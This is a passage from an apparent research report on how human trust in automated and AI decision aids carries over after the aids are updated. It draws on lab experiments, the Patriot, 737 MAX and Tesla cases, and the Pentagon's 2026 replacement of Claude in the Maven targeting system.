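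Rittenberg and colleagues did not measure reliance directly, but their accuracy figures give some indication of it. Participants whose aid improved from 50% got more answers right as it improved, although they said they trusted it less. They were presumably still using its advice when they were unsure. The group that started at 70% trusted the aid more as it improved, but the participants' own accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% throughout, so a survey of trust would have ranked the two groups' progress in the wrong order. In the last three blocks the aid was always right, so the 70% group was overruling a correct recommendation in 15% to 20% of trials.

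Expertise may change how much an update affects an operator's decisions. In one of Liu's other datasets, 223 people with an average of 15 years' experience in dermatology judged skin images. Wrong advice from the AI lowered their accuracy from 51% to 44%, while in a similar experiment it lowered the accuracy of non-experts judging art from 51% to 34%. But when the dermatology participants were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only about 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the art judges. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, and neither experiment changed the aid partway through. If military operators resemble the dermatology group, though, they will lose less from an update's new errors and gain less from its improvements than non-experts would.

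### Relearning with little feedback

The quick adjustments in these experiments depended on people finding out when the aid was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by giving or withholding feedback. Participants answered hard questions about physics, probability and logic, then answered five of them again after discussing each with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it could argue for either answer, regardless of its record. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. One of the four experiments varied both feedback and the chatbot's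 accuracy, and it found the same dependence on feedback.

The chatbot could depart from its track record only in the last conversation, so the study measures how people learn that record, not how they relearn after a lasting change. It is also an extreme case, because participants argued with a persuasive chatbot and had little knowledge of their own to check its claims against. People in an earlier trial had got the questions right less than half the time.

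People can sometimes adjust their trust without outside feedback if they can judge the cases themselves. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did this with a human adviser, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were. Participants in Rittenberg and colleagues' study eventually trusted the declining aid less without being told the answers, and trust followed reliability more closely in those who were more confident in their own colour judgements. A trained operator with a clear picture is in a good position to judge the aid's labels herself. In haze she can see less, and in either condition she has to look at the picture before she can disagree with the label.

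*A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from the defence company Thales, comes closer to military conditions. Fer and colleagues say that the true answer is hard to obtain in most settings, particularly military ones. In their experiment, 53 volunteers looked for soldiers in 30 photographs in each of five sessions, with two days between sessions. They made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They received feedback the next day. One group received its own score and the AI's, another received the true answer and an explanation for six of the photographs, and the third received only a ranking.

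Trust varied a lot in the first session and then settled. The researchers built a statistical model to predict each trust rating, and its best versions explained about 70% of the variation. Leaving out a person's initial trust reduced this by 18 percentage points, far more than leaving out any other predictor. Leaving out the running totals for score feedback or for the six explained cases slightly improved the predictions. This is weak evidence against next-day feedback, because those totals were zero for everyone outside the relevant group. The model also used each participant's identity as a predictor, so it may do worse with people whose ratings were not in its data. Still, the results fit the earlier evidence that people start with an opinion of an aid and revise it slowly.

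With sparse feedback, operators would need many more contacts to adjust than the students in the ship experiments did. If an operator learns the truth about one contact in 20 and adjusts to each result as the students did, she would need about 460 contacts to get halfway to the aid's new reliability at a learning rate of 0.03, and about 1,400 at 0.01. This assumes that she weighs each result as heavily as a student who saw the answer seconds later. It also assumes that she learns as fast after months of use as at the start, which may be optimistic, since Yu, Conway and colleagues found that trust changes more slowly as people become familiar with a system.

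Outside the laboratory, people could also adjust more easily to a rise in an aid's reliability than to a fall, the reverse of what happened in the experiments. Participants in the ship experiments saw the right answer whether or not they had accepted the aid's advice. An operator who checks only the contacts where she distrusts the aid may take longer to discover that its reliability has fallen than that it has risen, even if learning of an error affects her trust more than learning of a success.

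Late feedback causes another problem after an update, which none of these experiments reproduced. If confirmation of a vehicle's identity takes ten days to reach the operator, all the feedback she gets in the first ten days after the update is about the old version's labels. Unless the reports include a version number, she may credit the new version with the old one's successes, or blame it for mistakes that retraining has already corrected.

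## Case reports of changed systems in service: Patriot, the 737 MAX and Tesla cars

The volunteers in these experiments used an aid for minutes or days and had little to lose. Accident investigators study trained people doing their real jobs, sometimes with systems that have changed in service. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system failed in different ways in 1991 and 2003. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018 after Boeing changed the behaviour of an aircraft that pilots thought they knew. Tesla changes its cars' driver-assistance software through over-the-air updates, but there is much less evidence of how those updates affected drivers.

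Engineers wrote the rules by hand in the Patriot and 737 MAX systems, and nobody retrained a model. The cases therefore provide little evidence about how errors shift after retraining, and more about how people cope when a system no longer behaves as they expect. Investigators can usually establish whether the behaviour changed and whether anyone told the operators, but they have more difficulty establishing whether trust formed before the change contributed to the outcome.

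### Patriot at Dhahran in 1991

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for the US Congress, traced the failure to the battery's software.

Engineers designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and expected a battery to run for only a few hours before moving. In the Gulf, the Army generally kept batteries in fixed positions and used them against Scuds, which flew more than twice as fast as the targets in the original design.

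When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile should be next and processes only the radar returns from the area around that point, called the range gate. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the missile's echo. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer converted the count into seconds using 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so each tick lost about a ten-millionth of a second. The loss grew for as long as the system ran:

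| Hours of continuous running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The gate's shift is the timing error multiplied by the target's speed, about 2,000 metres per second in these figures. Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting it would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero.

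The system's accuracy therefore fell with every hour of running, without any update. An update may also have played a part. Robert Skeel, a mathematician, argued in 1992 that an earlier wartime modification had introduced a more accurate time conversion in some parts of the program but not others. When the computer subtracted one time from another, equal errors would largely cancel out, but an error in only one of the times would remain. If he was right, a partial fix exposed an old fault. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict.

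Operators received a warning, but it was too vague to act on. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Its officials thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed that other units did not run their systems for so long. They still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February, they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that a software change was coming, but did not specify how long a run would cause a problem.

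The officials could have worked this out from the Israeli data, since a shift of 20% in eight hours implies 50% in 20 hours. They did not do the calculation because they assumed no one would run a battery long enough for it to fail. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 20% and taken the battery out of operation for less than five minutes a day. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because of delays in arranging transport.

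Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways a user can lose track of a change, and this case is closest to the one where she has information in a form she can't use. Announcing a correction may also have made a restart seem less urgent, but GAO gives no evidence of how crews understood the message.

The evidence does not show that trust carryover caused the deaths. GAO lists interviews with software, project and headquarters officials but none with the battery's crew, so its report does not establish what the crew believed. The crew also had no wrong recommendation to accept, because the system did not track the Scud. The clearest outdated assumption was the officials' expectation that batteries would run for short periods, when units in the field no longer used them that way.

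### Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot had changed by the time it returned to Iraq in 2003. The Pentagon had spent $3 billion since the first war on improving its ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). US crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. However, two of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen.

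The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British board of inquiry found that the programmed criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. It also failed to answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a power fault that its crew could not see. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification method, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew saw little of the surrounding air traffic.

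In the F/A-18 incident, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human factors behind the shootings. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. He thinks the interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for the missile, and that the crew probably did not know they had fired at an aircraft.

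#### What the operators believed

Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone intervenes. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using automatic mode. The Army used that mode against Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, when engagements were too complex and fast for people to control directly, and was very confident in it afterwards. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war.

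*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its crews, describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Users still believed that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles, although a series of operational tests had shown that it could misclassify targets. Later software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and operator training did not cover it.

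The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also found that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software and that the operating procedure was largely automatic. The board considered this suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor fit for Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and crews engaged nine ballistic missiles.

The mix of friendly and enemy targets can make the same aid much less trustworthy. Suppose an aid correctly detects every missile but wrongly labels two of 41,000 friendly flights as hostile. With nine real missiles, its hostile labels are right 9 times out of 11, or 82%. With 900 missiles they are right more than 99% of the time. The aid is equally good at telling aircraft from missiles in both cases, but an operator who accepts every hostile label is much more likely to kill a friendly crew in the first. (The real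 calculation is more complicated, because many of the 41,000 flights may never have come within a battery's view.)

#### Whether a change contributed

None of these investigations found that a software update had made Patriot worse at recognising friendly aircraft. Earlier tests had shown this weakness, and the upgrades had only partly fixed it. Patriot's missions and the surrounding air traffic had changed more clearly than its classification errors. As the Army added automation over about 25 years, operators also went from controlling engagements to supervising a computer. Hawley found that training and procedures did not keep up.

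A change in procedure did contribute to the F/A-18's loss. After the Tornado shooting, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing and commanders could take a second look at any target. When the false missile track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure.

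Under the new procedure, returning a launcher to ready could remove the last barrier to firing. This resembles what might happen if an update gave a familiar control a more dangerous effect. But the director could have made the same mistake without any earlier experience of the control, and Hawley does not say what the director had learned before the procedure changed.

#### How far trust explains the shootings

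The evidence that trust was a cause is stronger for the Tornado's loss than for Dhahran. The British board's list of contributing factors included crew training and firing doctrine, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board also found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. It estimated that they had about a minute to decide, but Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds, in which even a suspicious operator could have done little.

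Hawley makes the strongest case that trust carried over from the 1991 war. He warned after that war that the Army was heading for trouble with the automatic mode, and he had access to the Army's findings on the shootings. But because his warning came true, he may give it too much weight in explaining them. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish exactly why the incidents happened.

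The operators who shot down the Tornado were newly trained, according to a US Central Command report described by FlightGlobal. Their trust probably did not come from long experience with an earlier version, but more likely from instructors and procedures that still reflected the system's reputation from the first Gulf War. Update notices sent only to experienced users would miss such operators.

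#### The next software version

After 2003, the Army developed a software upgrade called Post-Deployment Build 6 to address many of the faults that appeared in Iraq. Hawley's team observed crews preparing for its operational test in 2005 and 2006. The crews completed their training events but did not meet the performance objectives. In the test, shootings of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that could lead to them, were still far too frequent. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for.

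These crews knew they had a new version and had been trained on it, so the case shows that telling people about an update is not always enough. It does not show that the new version was worse or that trust formed on the old version caused the failures, because crews on the two versions did not face the same test. Hawley also criticised the testers for relying too heavily on questionnaires. Operators who don't know what a new version requires of them can't report everything they have failed to understand.

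The Army later accepted that Patriot can be wrong. It added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when operators faced situations they had not trained for.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX, the newest version of a design that had been in service for half a century. It had larger engines mounted further forward than on earlier versions, and The Independent reported that this affected its aerodynamics. According to Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle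 like its predecessors when the nose rose too high.

MCAS acted on the horizontal stabiliser, the movable surface at the tail that helps to set the aircraft's pitch. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains how it worked in the version that crashed:

1. MCAS could activate only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up.
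2. One flight-control computer was in charge on each flight. It took the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from the sensor on its own side of the aircraft.
3. If that angle exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
4. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the high reading persisted for more than five seconds after the system reset, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

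On flight 610, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to the false angle.

#### What pilots of earlier versions had learned

The MAX differed from earlier 737s in ways that could make sound habits wrong. Some of the differences on the aircraft that crashed were as follows:

| On earlier 737s | On Lion Air's 737 MAX |
|---|---|
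| Pulling back on the control column stops the stabiliser from pushing the nose down | Pulling back does not stop it while MCAS is active |
| An "AOA DISAGREE" message appears when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds (standard on new aircraft since 2006) | The message does not appear |
| MCAS is absent | MCAS can push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor |

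Boeing disabled the column's protection on purpose, because otherwise a pilot pulling back would have stopped MCAS. The message was missing by mistake. Boeing had intended to make it standard on the MAX, but the software displayed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20% of airlines had bought the indicator, and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It concluded that the error did not affect safety and planned to correct the software in 2020.

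Boeing regarded the message as supplementary information, and its checklist did not ask pilots to take any action. KNKT considered the message's absence more serious. Pilots trained on earlier versions would have known the message but not that the MAX could fail to show it, so they could have taken its absence as a sign that the sensors agreed. An operator could make a similar mistake if an update stopped her aid from displaying a low-confidence warning.

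#### Why the manuals left MCAS out

KNKT found that pilots' manuals and training contained no information about MCAS, which left flight crews unaware of it and its effects. In a September 2020 report, the US House committee that investigated the two MAX crashes (the second was in Ethiopia in March 2019) linked the omission to Boeing's aim of selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training.

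The committee cited minutes from a 2013 Boeing meeting where staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function could increase certification and training requirements. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In 2016, a Boeing pilot asked the US aviation regulator to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the regulator agreed.

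Boeing thus had a financial reason to keep the list of differences short. Pilots could qualify on the MAX through differences training, which covers only what differs between two variants of an aircraft, so the course left out any difference that was not on the list. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, advises developers to explain departures from a system's design philosophy to its existing users. That advice is hard to apply to MCAS because Boeing designed it to preserve the familiar feel of the aircraft. In Soh and colleagues' model, trust transfers more strongly between cases a person judges similar. Boeing had made the MAX feel more like earlier 737s while changing what the controls could do.

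#### Whether old expectations caused the crash

Pilots could not have trusted or distrusted MCAS, because they did not know that it existed. They could, however, have carried over a mental model of the 737, and there is some direct evidence that one crew did. On the flight before the crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. The captain wrote in the technical log that the speed trim system, a familiar function that adjusts the stabiliser, was running in the wrong direction. He had fitted the behaviour of MCAS into his knowledge of older aircraft. His crew nevertheless switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

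The crew of flight 610 did not solve the problem. The captain kept the aircraft under control by repeatedly using the trim switches to raise the nose, then handed control to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing. In one activation, MCAS moved the trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft kept descending.

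The first officer might have acted this way because he believed that pulling back would stop the nose-down trim, or because he didn't know what to do. KNKT pointed to his training and earlier difficulties in handling aircraft, the captain's failure to explain the situation, and the heavy workload. It did not conclude that he was relying on the old column protection. The pilots also did not discuss the faults recorded on earlier flights, whereas an engineer had briefed the previous crew.

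There is strong evidence that the change and the missing information contributed to the accident, but weaker evidence that these pilots acted on expectations formed on earlier 737s. MCAS moved the aircraft rather than merely advising the crew, so the case is more similar to a system that acts by itself than to a military recommendation aid.

### Tesla's over-the-air updates

Tesla can change how its driver-assistance software behaves while the car's name and much of its screen stay the same. The software includes neural networks that Tesla retrains, so it resembles a modern target-recognition aid more than Patriot or MCAS does. Drivers normally receive release notes on the car's screen, but these can't cover errors that Tesla has not yet found.

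In October 2021, Tesla filed a recall notice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, over a new version of its Full Self-Driving Beta software. The version, released on 23 October, affected about 11,700 cars, some of which began to give false collision warnings or brake unexpectedly. Tesla attributed this to a communication fault between two onboard chips. It soon went back to the earlier version, then issued a corrected one, and said it knew of no crashes caused by the fault.

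The car's behaviour changed, but the filing contains no evidence that trust in the earlier version caused harm. A driver notices unexpected braking at once, but she might not notice that a new version fails to detect stopped lorries until she meets one. A software fault caused the unexpected braking, so even this case does not show what happens when retraining changes where a model makes errors.

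In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and used an update to add alerts and checks on drivers' attention while they used Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature. In April 2024, NHTSA reported a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it had crashed. These findings suggest that drivers trusted the system too much, but do not show that this trust came from using an earlier version. It could have come from Tesla's advertising or the name "Autopilot".

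Naturalistic studies, which observe people in everyday driving, do not fill this gap. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, recorded six months of driving her own Tesla and in 2017 reported problems with mode confusion and with forming a mental model. Researchers at MIT later studied where drivers looked before and after 290 occasions when they turned Autopilot off, and found that drivers looked away from the road more while it was on. Neither study tested whether drivers adjusted correctly to an update, which would require recordings of the same drivers using both versions and a record of how each version performed.

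### What accident reports can show about trust

Investigators can establish the sequence of events fairly well when the system records it. Lion Air's flight recorders captured each movement of the trim, and GAO could date every step from the Israeli data to the arrival of the corrected software. But Patriot had no built-in recorder in 1991, and US commanders declined to connect portable ones because they feared this would shut the system down unexpectedly. The Army therefore relied partly on Israeli recordings to learn how its own system was performing. If an aid does not log its version and outputs, investigators cannot tell whether the old version would have handled the same case better.

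Investigators have less direct evidence of trust. Training material shows what instructors taught, which may differ from what an operator believed when she made a decision. Interviews take place after she knows the outcome, and she may face punishment. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since details that look decisive afterwards may not have stood out at the time.

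Accident files also leave out most occasions on which trust did no harm. The Patriot crews who engaged the nine Iraqi missiles belonged to the same force and shared its culture of trusting the system. Their successes don't prove that this trust was calibrated, but studying only the two friendly-fire shootdowns would make it look worse than it was. To estimate the effect of trust, investigators would need to know how often sceptical crews hesitated and let a real missile through, and how often they saved a friendly aircraft.

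The last two flights of the Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed are the closest these cases come to a controlled comparison, because the aircraft had the same sensor fault on both. The first crew survived without any training on MCAS, which shows that not knowing about the system did not make a crash inevitable. But the crews differed in briefing, skill and teamwork, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expectations formed on earlier 737s.

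A better test would compare operators who moved from an old version with operators who had trained only on the new one. If trust carryover were the cause, the first group should do worse only on cases where the new version had lost accuracy. Investigators could start collecting this evidence by recording which versions each operator had used, for how long, and what notice of changes the operator had received. Such evidence can be missing from public records, as in Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA, where the company has treated the software version as confidential business information.

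## How often military aids now change

The US Army modified Patriot's software six times during the 1991 Gulf War. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to give its forces new commercial AI models within a month of public release. It also replaced the language model in its main targeting software during a year of operations against Iran. Officials, contractors and reporters have described the orders, deadlines and disputes in some detail, but none of their public accounts measures what users trusted, checked or accepted before and after the change.

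### The 30-day demand

Pete Hegseth wrote in a strategy memorandum dated 9 January that his department could not work with models that were months or years old (Department of War, 2026, the name the US Defense Department now uses). He directed the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's shared AI programmes, to agree a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He also made this a primary criterion for buying models.

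Hegseth's memorandum requires vendors to make it possible to install frontier models within 30 days, but it does not require commanders to install them. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, overstate this as a requirement to adopt the models within 30 days. But Hegseth also wanted "rapid model updates across all echelons", so commanders are clearly under pressure to update. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a presidential memorandum signed on 5 June did mandate deployment within a month.

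A 30-day limit shortens the wait for each version but does not set how often versions change. Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available in its Top Secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). With waits that long, a department will probably skip many releases and keep each version for a long time. If the wait falls to a month, operators could receive nearly every release.

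In May, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, said he expected rival developers to match Anthropic's best model every month or two, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Suppose a target-recognition aid also changed every two months. By the earlier rough estimate, an operator with sparse feedback would need about 3,200 clear-view contacts to relearn where the aid fails. At 50 such contacts a day, that would take 64 days, so a new version could arrive before she had finished learning the last one.

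Drift also makes old models less reliable, which is a good reason to update quickly. Michael also argued that relying on one supplier could leave troops with a model that had fallen behind its rivals. However, commercial release dates depend on the developer's business, not on conditions at the front. A newer general model may also be worse at a particular military task, as GPT-5 Mini was at grading search results.

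Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to fast adoption, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any such requirement not set by statute. He also ordered special hiring and pay measures and asked for talent development plans. Each service chief and combatant commander had to name an AI integration lead to develop AI capabilities and ways of fighting together. These leads could tell operators what changed in each new version, but the memorandum doesn't assign anyone that task.

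### Replacing Claude in Maven

The Maven Smart System is a software platform built by Palantir that combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and other data for commanders and analysts. It can detect objects in drone video, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Until 2026 it also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic.

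In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described Claude's role as closer to a chatbot's than an independent agent's. It sat on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Sources told the BBC that Claude and other language models worked on Maven's data for tasks such as identifying potential targets, and that officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors (reproduced in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

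A language model in this role can make errors other than mislabelling vehicles, such as leaving out the one report that contradicts the others or confusing two villages with similar names. A user who had caught Claude confusing place names might check every place name and skim the rest. If the replacement were careful with names but dropped reports, that user could miss the omissions.

The model swap began with a dispute over terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. He formally designated the company a supply-chain risk in early March. A 6 March memorandum gave commanders 180 days to remove the products, according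 to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

The deadline slipped twice, from 27 August under Hegseth's six-month limit to 2 September under the March memorandum's 180-day limit, and then to 29 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained the second, nearly identical memorandum that set the last date, which was dated 2 April. Units could also ask to continue past the deadline for mission-critical work if they had no alternative and submitted a plan for managing the risk (Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026)).

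Meanwhile the department looked for other suppliers. In its 1 May release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Department of War announced agreements to use the technology of eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these companies mainly supply computing services, and approval for a network does not put a company's model into a particular program, so the agreements do not mean that Maven received eight new models. Kane and Chaudhry still argue that the department went from one approved vendor to eight without a matching increase in staff and facilities to evaluate their models.

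Nobody has published a date on which Maven stopped using Claude. The main public statements are as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Emil Michael | All Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", and about 90% of classified work overall |
| 5 October | A Pentagon official | The department had stopped using Anthropic's products |
| 5 October | Anonymous sources, including former officials and contractors | Staff had still used Claude the week before, for analysis and in operations against Iran |
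| 11 October | Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer | The Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact |
| 20 November | Emil Michael | The Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" |

Michael's September figures come from Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*; the October statements from the BBC report; Sankar's from Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*; and the last from Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael and the BBC's sources may both be right, since staff could have kept using Claude through other tools after Palantir removed it from Maven. But the BBC's sources also said people used Claude in Maven, among other places, during the dispute, and didn't say when that ended.

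All the named speakers have an interest in the matter. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar's company sells Maven. "No operational impact" could mean only that the software kept running, which would not rule out a rise in wrong summaries that users didn't notice. Sankar gave no figures.

In March, the head of one government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). If Michael is right, Maven needed less than six months. The estimate may have been too cautious, or the department may have shortened its checks. Officials have not published the test results that would show which.

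Claude could also return. In August a federal court in California ruled against one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other. By 18 November, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and the administration had opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Bringing Claude back would be another model swap, and users would have to set aside what they had learned about its replacements.

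### What Maven's users learned about the change

Most users probably knew that Claude was being phased out, since the dispute was national news. Some also knew what replaced it. Michael said in September that Maven users who had seen newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT liked them much better than Anthropic's model, and found xAI's Grok far faster than both.

In the extension of Soh and colleagues' model, trust carries over more strongly when the operator thinks two versions are alike. A user who knows that a rival company made the new AI model has reason to think it differs from the old one, while a routine release from the same vendor keeps the product's name and may go unnoticed. The monthly releases that Hegseth wants could therefore produce more trust carryover than the widely reported swap.

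Knowing the new model's name still doesn't tell a user where it fails. *Scientific American* predicted in March that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. Its reporter thought power users would be the most exposed, since they had learned the model's weaknesses well enough to build elaborate workflows around it. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to hand over too much to machines), worried that the risk of it would be slightly higher in the early stages. These forecasts were made before most users had tried a replacement. The department declined to discuss the details of the transition with the magazine.

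Distrust could also carry over to a new tool. An IT contractor told Reuters in March, in the story that Military Times published, that career IT staff hated the decision because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor called Claude the best model and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Some staff delayed the change, others prepared to go back to Claude, and some returned to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. A user who gave up on AI tools in the spring might have missed a good replacement in the autumn.

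Replacing the model also meant that Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software, which used prompts and workflows that its builders had made with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Yu and colleagues found that a new prompt can itself change how many errors a model update introduces. A Maven user who noticed worse answers could not easily tell whether the cause was the new model, the new prompts or a fault in the rebuilt software.

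The military did train users in 2026, but the public descriptions of that training are about adopting the tools. In July, the task force behind GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal, taught sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* reports that the Marine Corps put Maven training materials on Intelink, a secure government network, and told commands to appoint people to lead Maven's introduction. Neither description mentions a lesson on how the new models' errors differ from Claude's. The department may have given such lessons on classified networks, where the public would not see them.

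Since then, choosing a model has become part of the user's job. Sankar said that users who build AI applications in the department pick the models themselves, from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron. On GenAI.mil, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Users can now compare answers from different models, but an analyst who opens a colleague's application may not know which model it uses, or that the colleague switched models last week.

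Users may also have little time to notice new errors. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is about 14 seconds a strike, less than half the time that the 1,000-contact example allowed for a single hand check. Other people may check the targets at other stages, but this pace suggests that the planner can't be the one who finds a new model's errors. At a congressional hearing in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn questioned whether people who supervise several AI systems at once could recognise a bad recommendation in time (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

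### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February, a strike, probably by the United States, hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Bloomberg put the death toll at 123 or more children, and reported in September that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Sankar disputes that account. He thinks human error is likely but defers to the final investigation report, which had not appeared by mid-October, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

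The strike is not evidence of trust carryover. It happened one day after Hegseth ordered the phase-out and before the Pentagon began testing replacements, so the swap can't have caused it. CBS News could not verify in March whether anyone had used Claude in the strike (CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*). If Bloomberg's account is right, staff trusted the system too much, but that alone would not show that their trust came from an earlier version.

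The strike led to another change in the software. Palantir says it has added AI agents that check a step in the targeting process that the company does not run. Users who believe the agents catch mistakes at that step may check it less carefully themselves. The agents would then reduce errors overall only if they caught more than the users began to miss, and Palantir has published no figures on either.

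### What the Pentagon records about users

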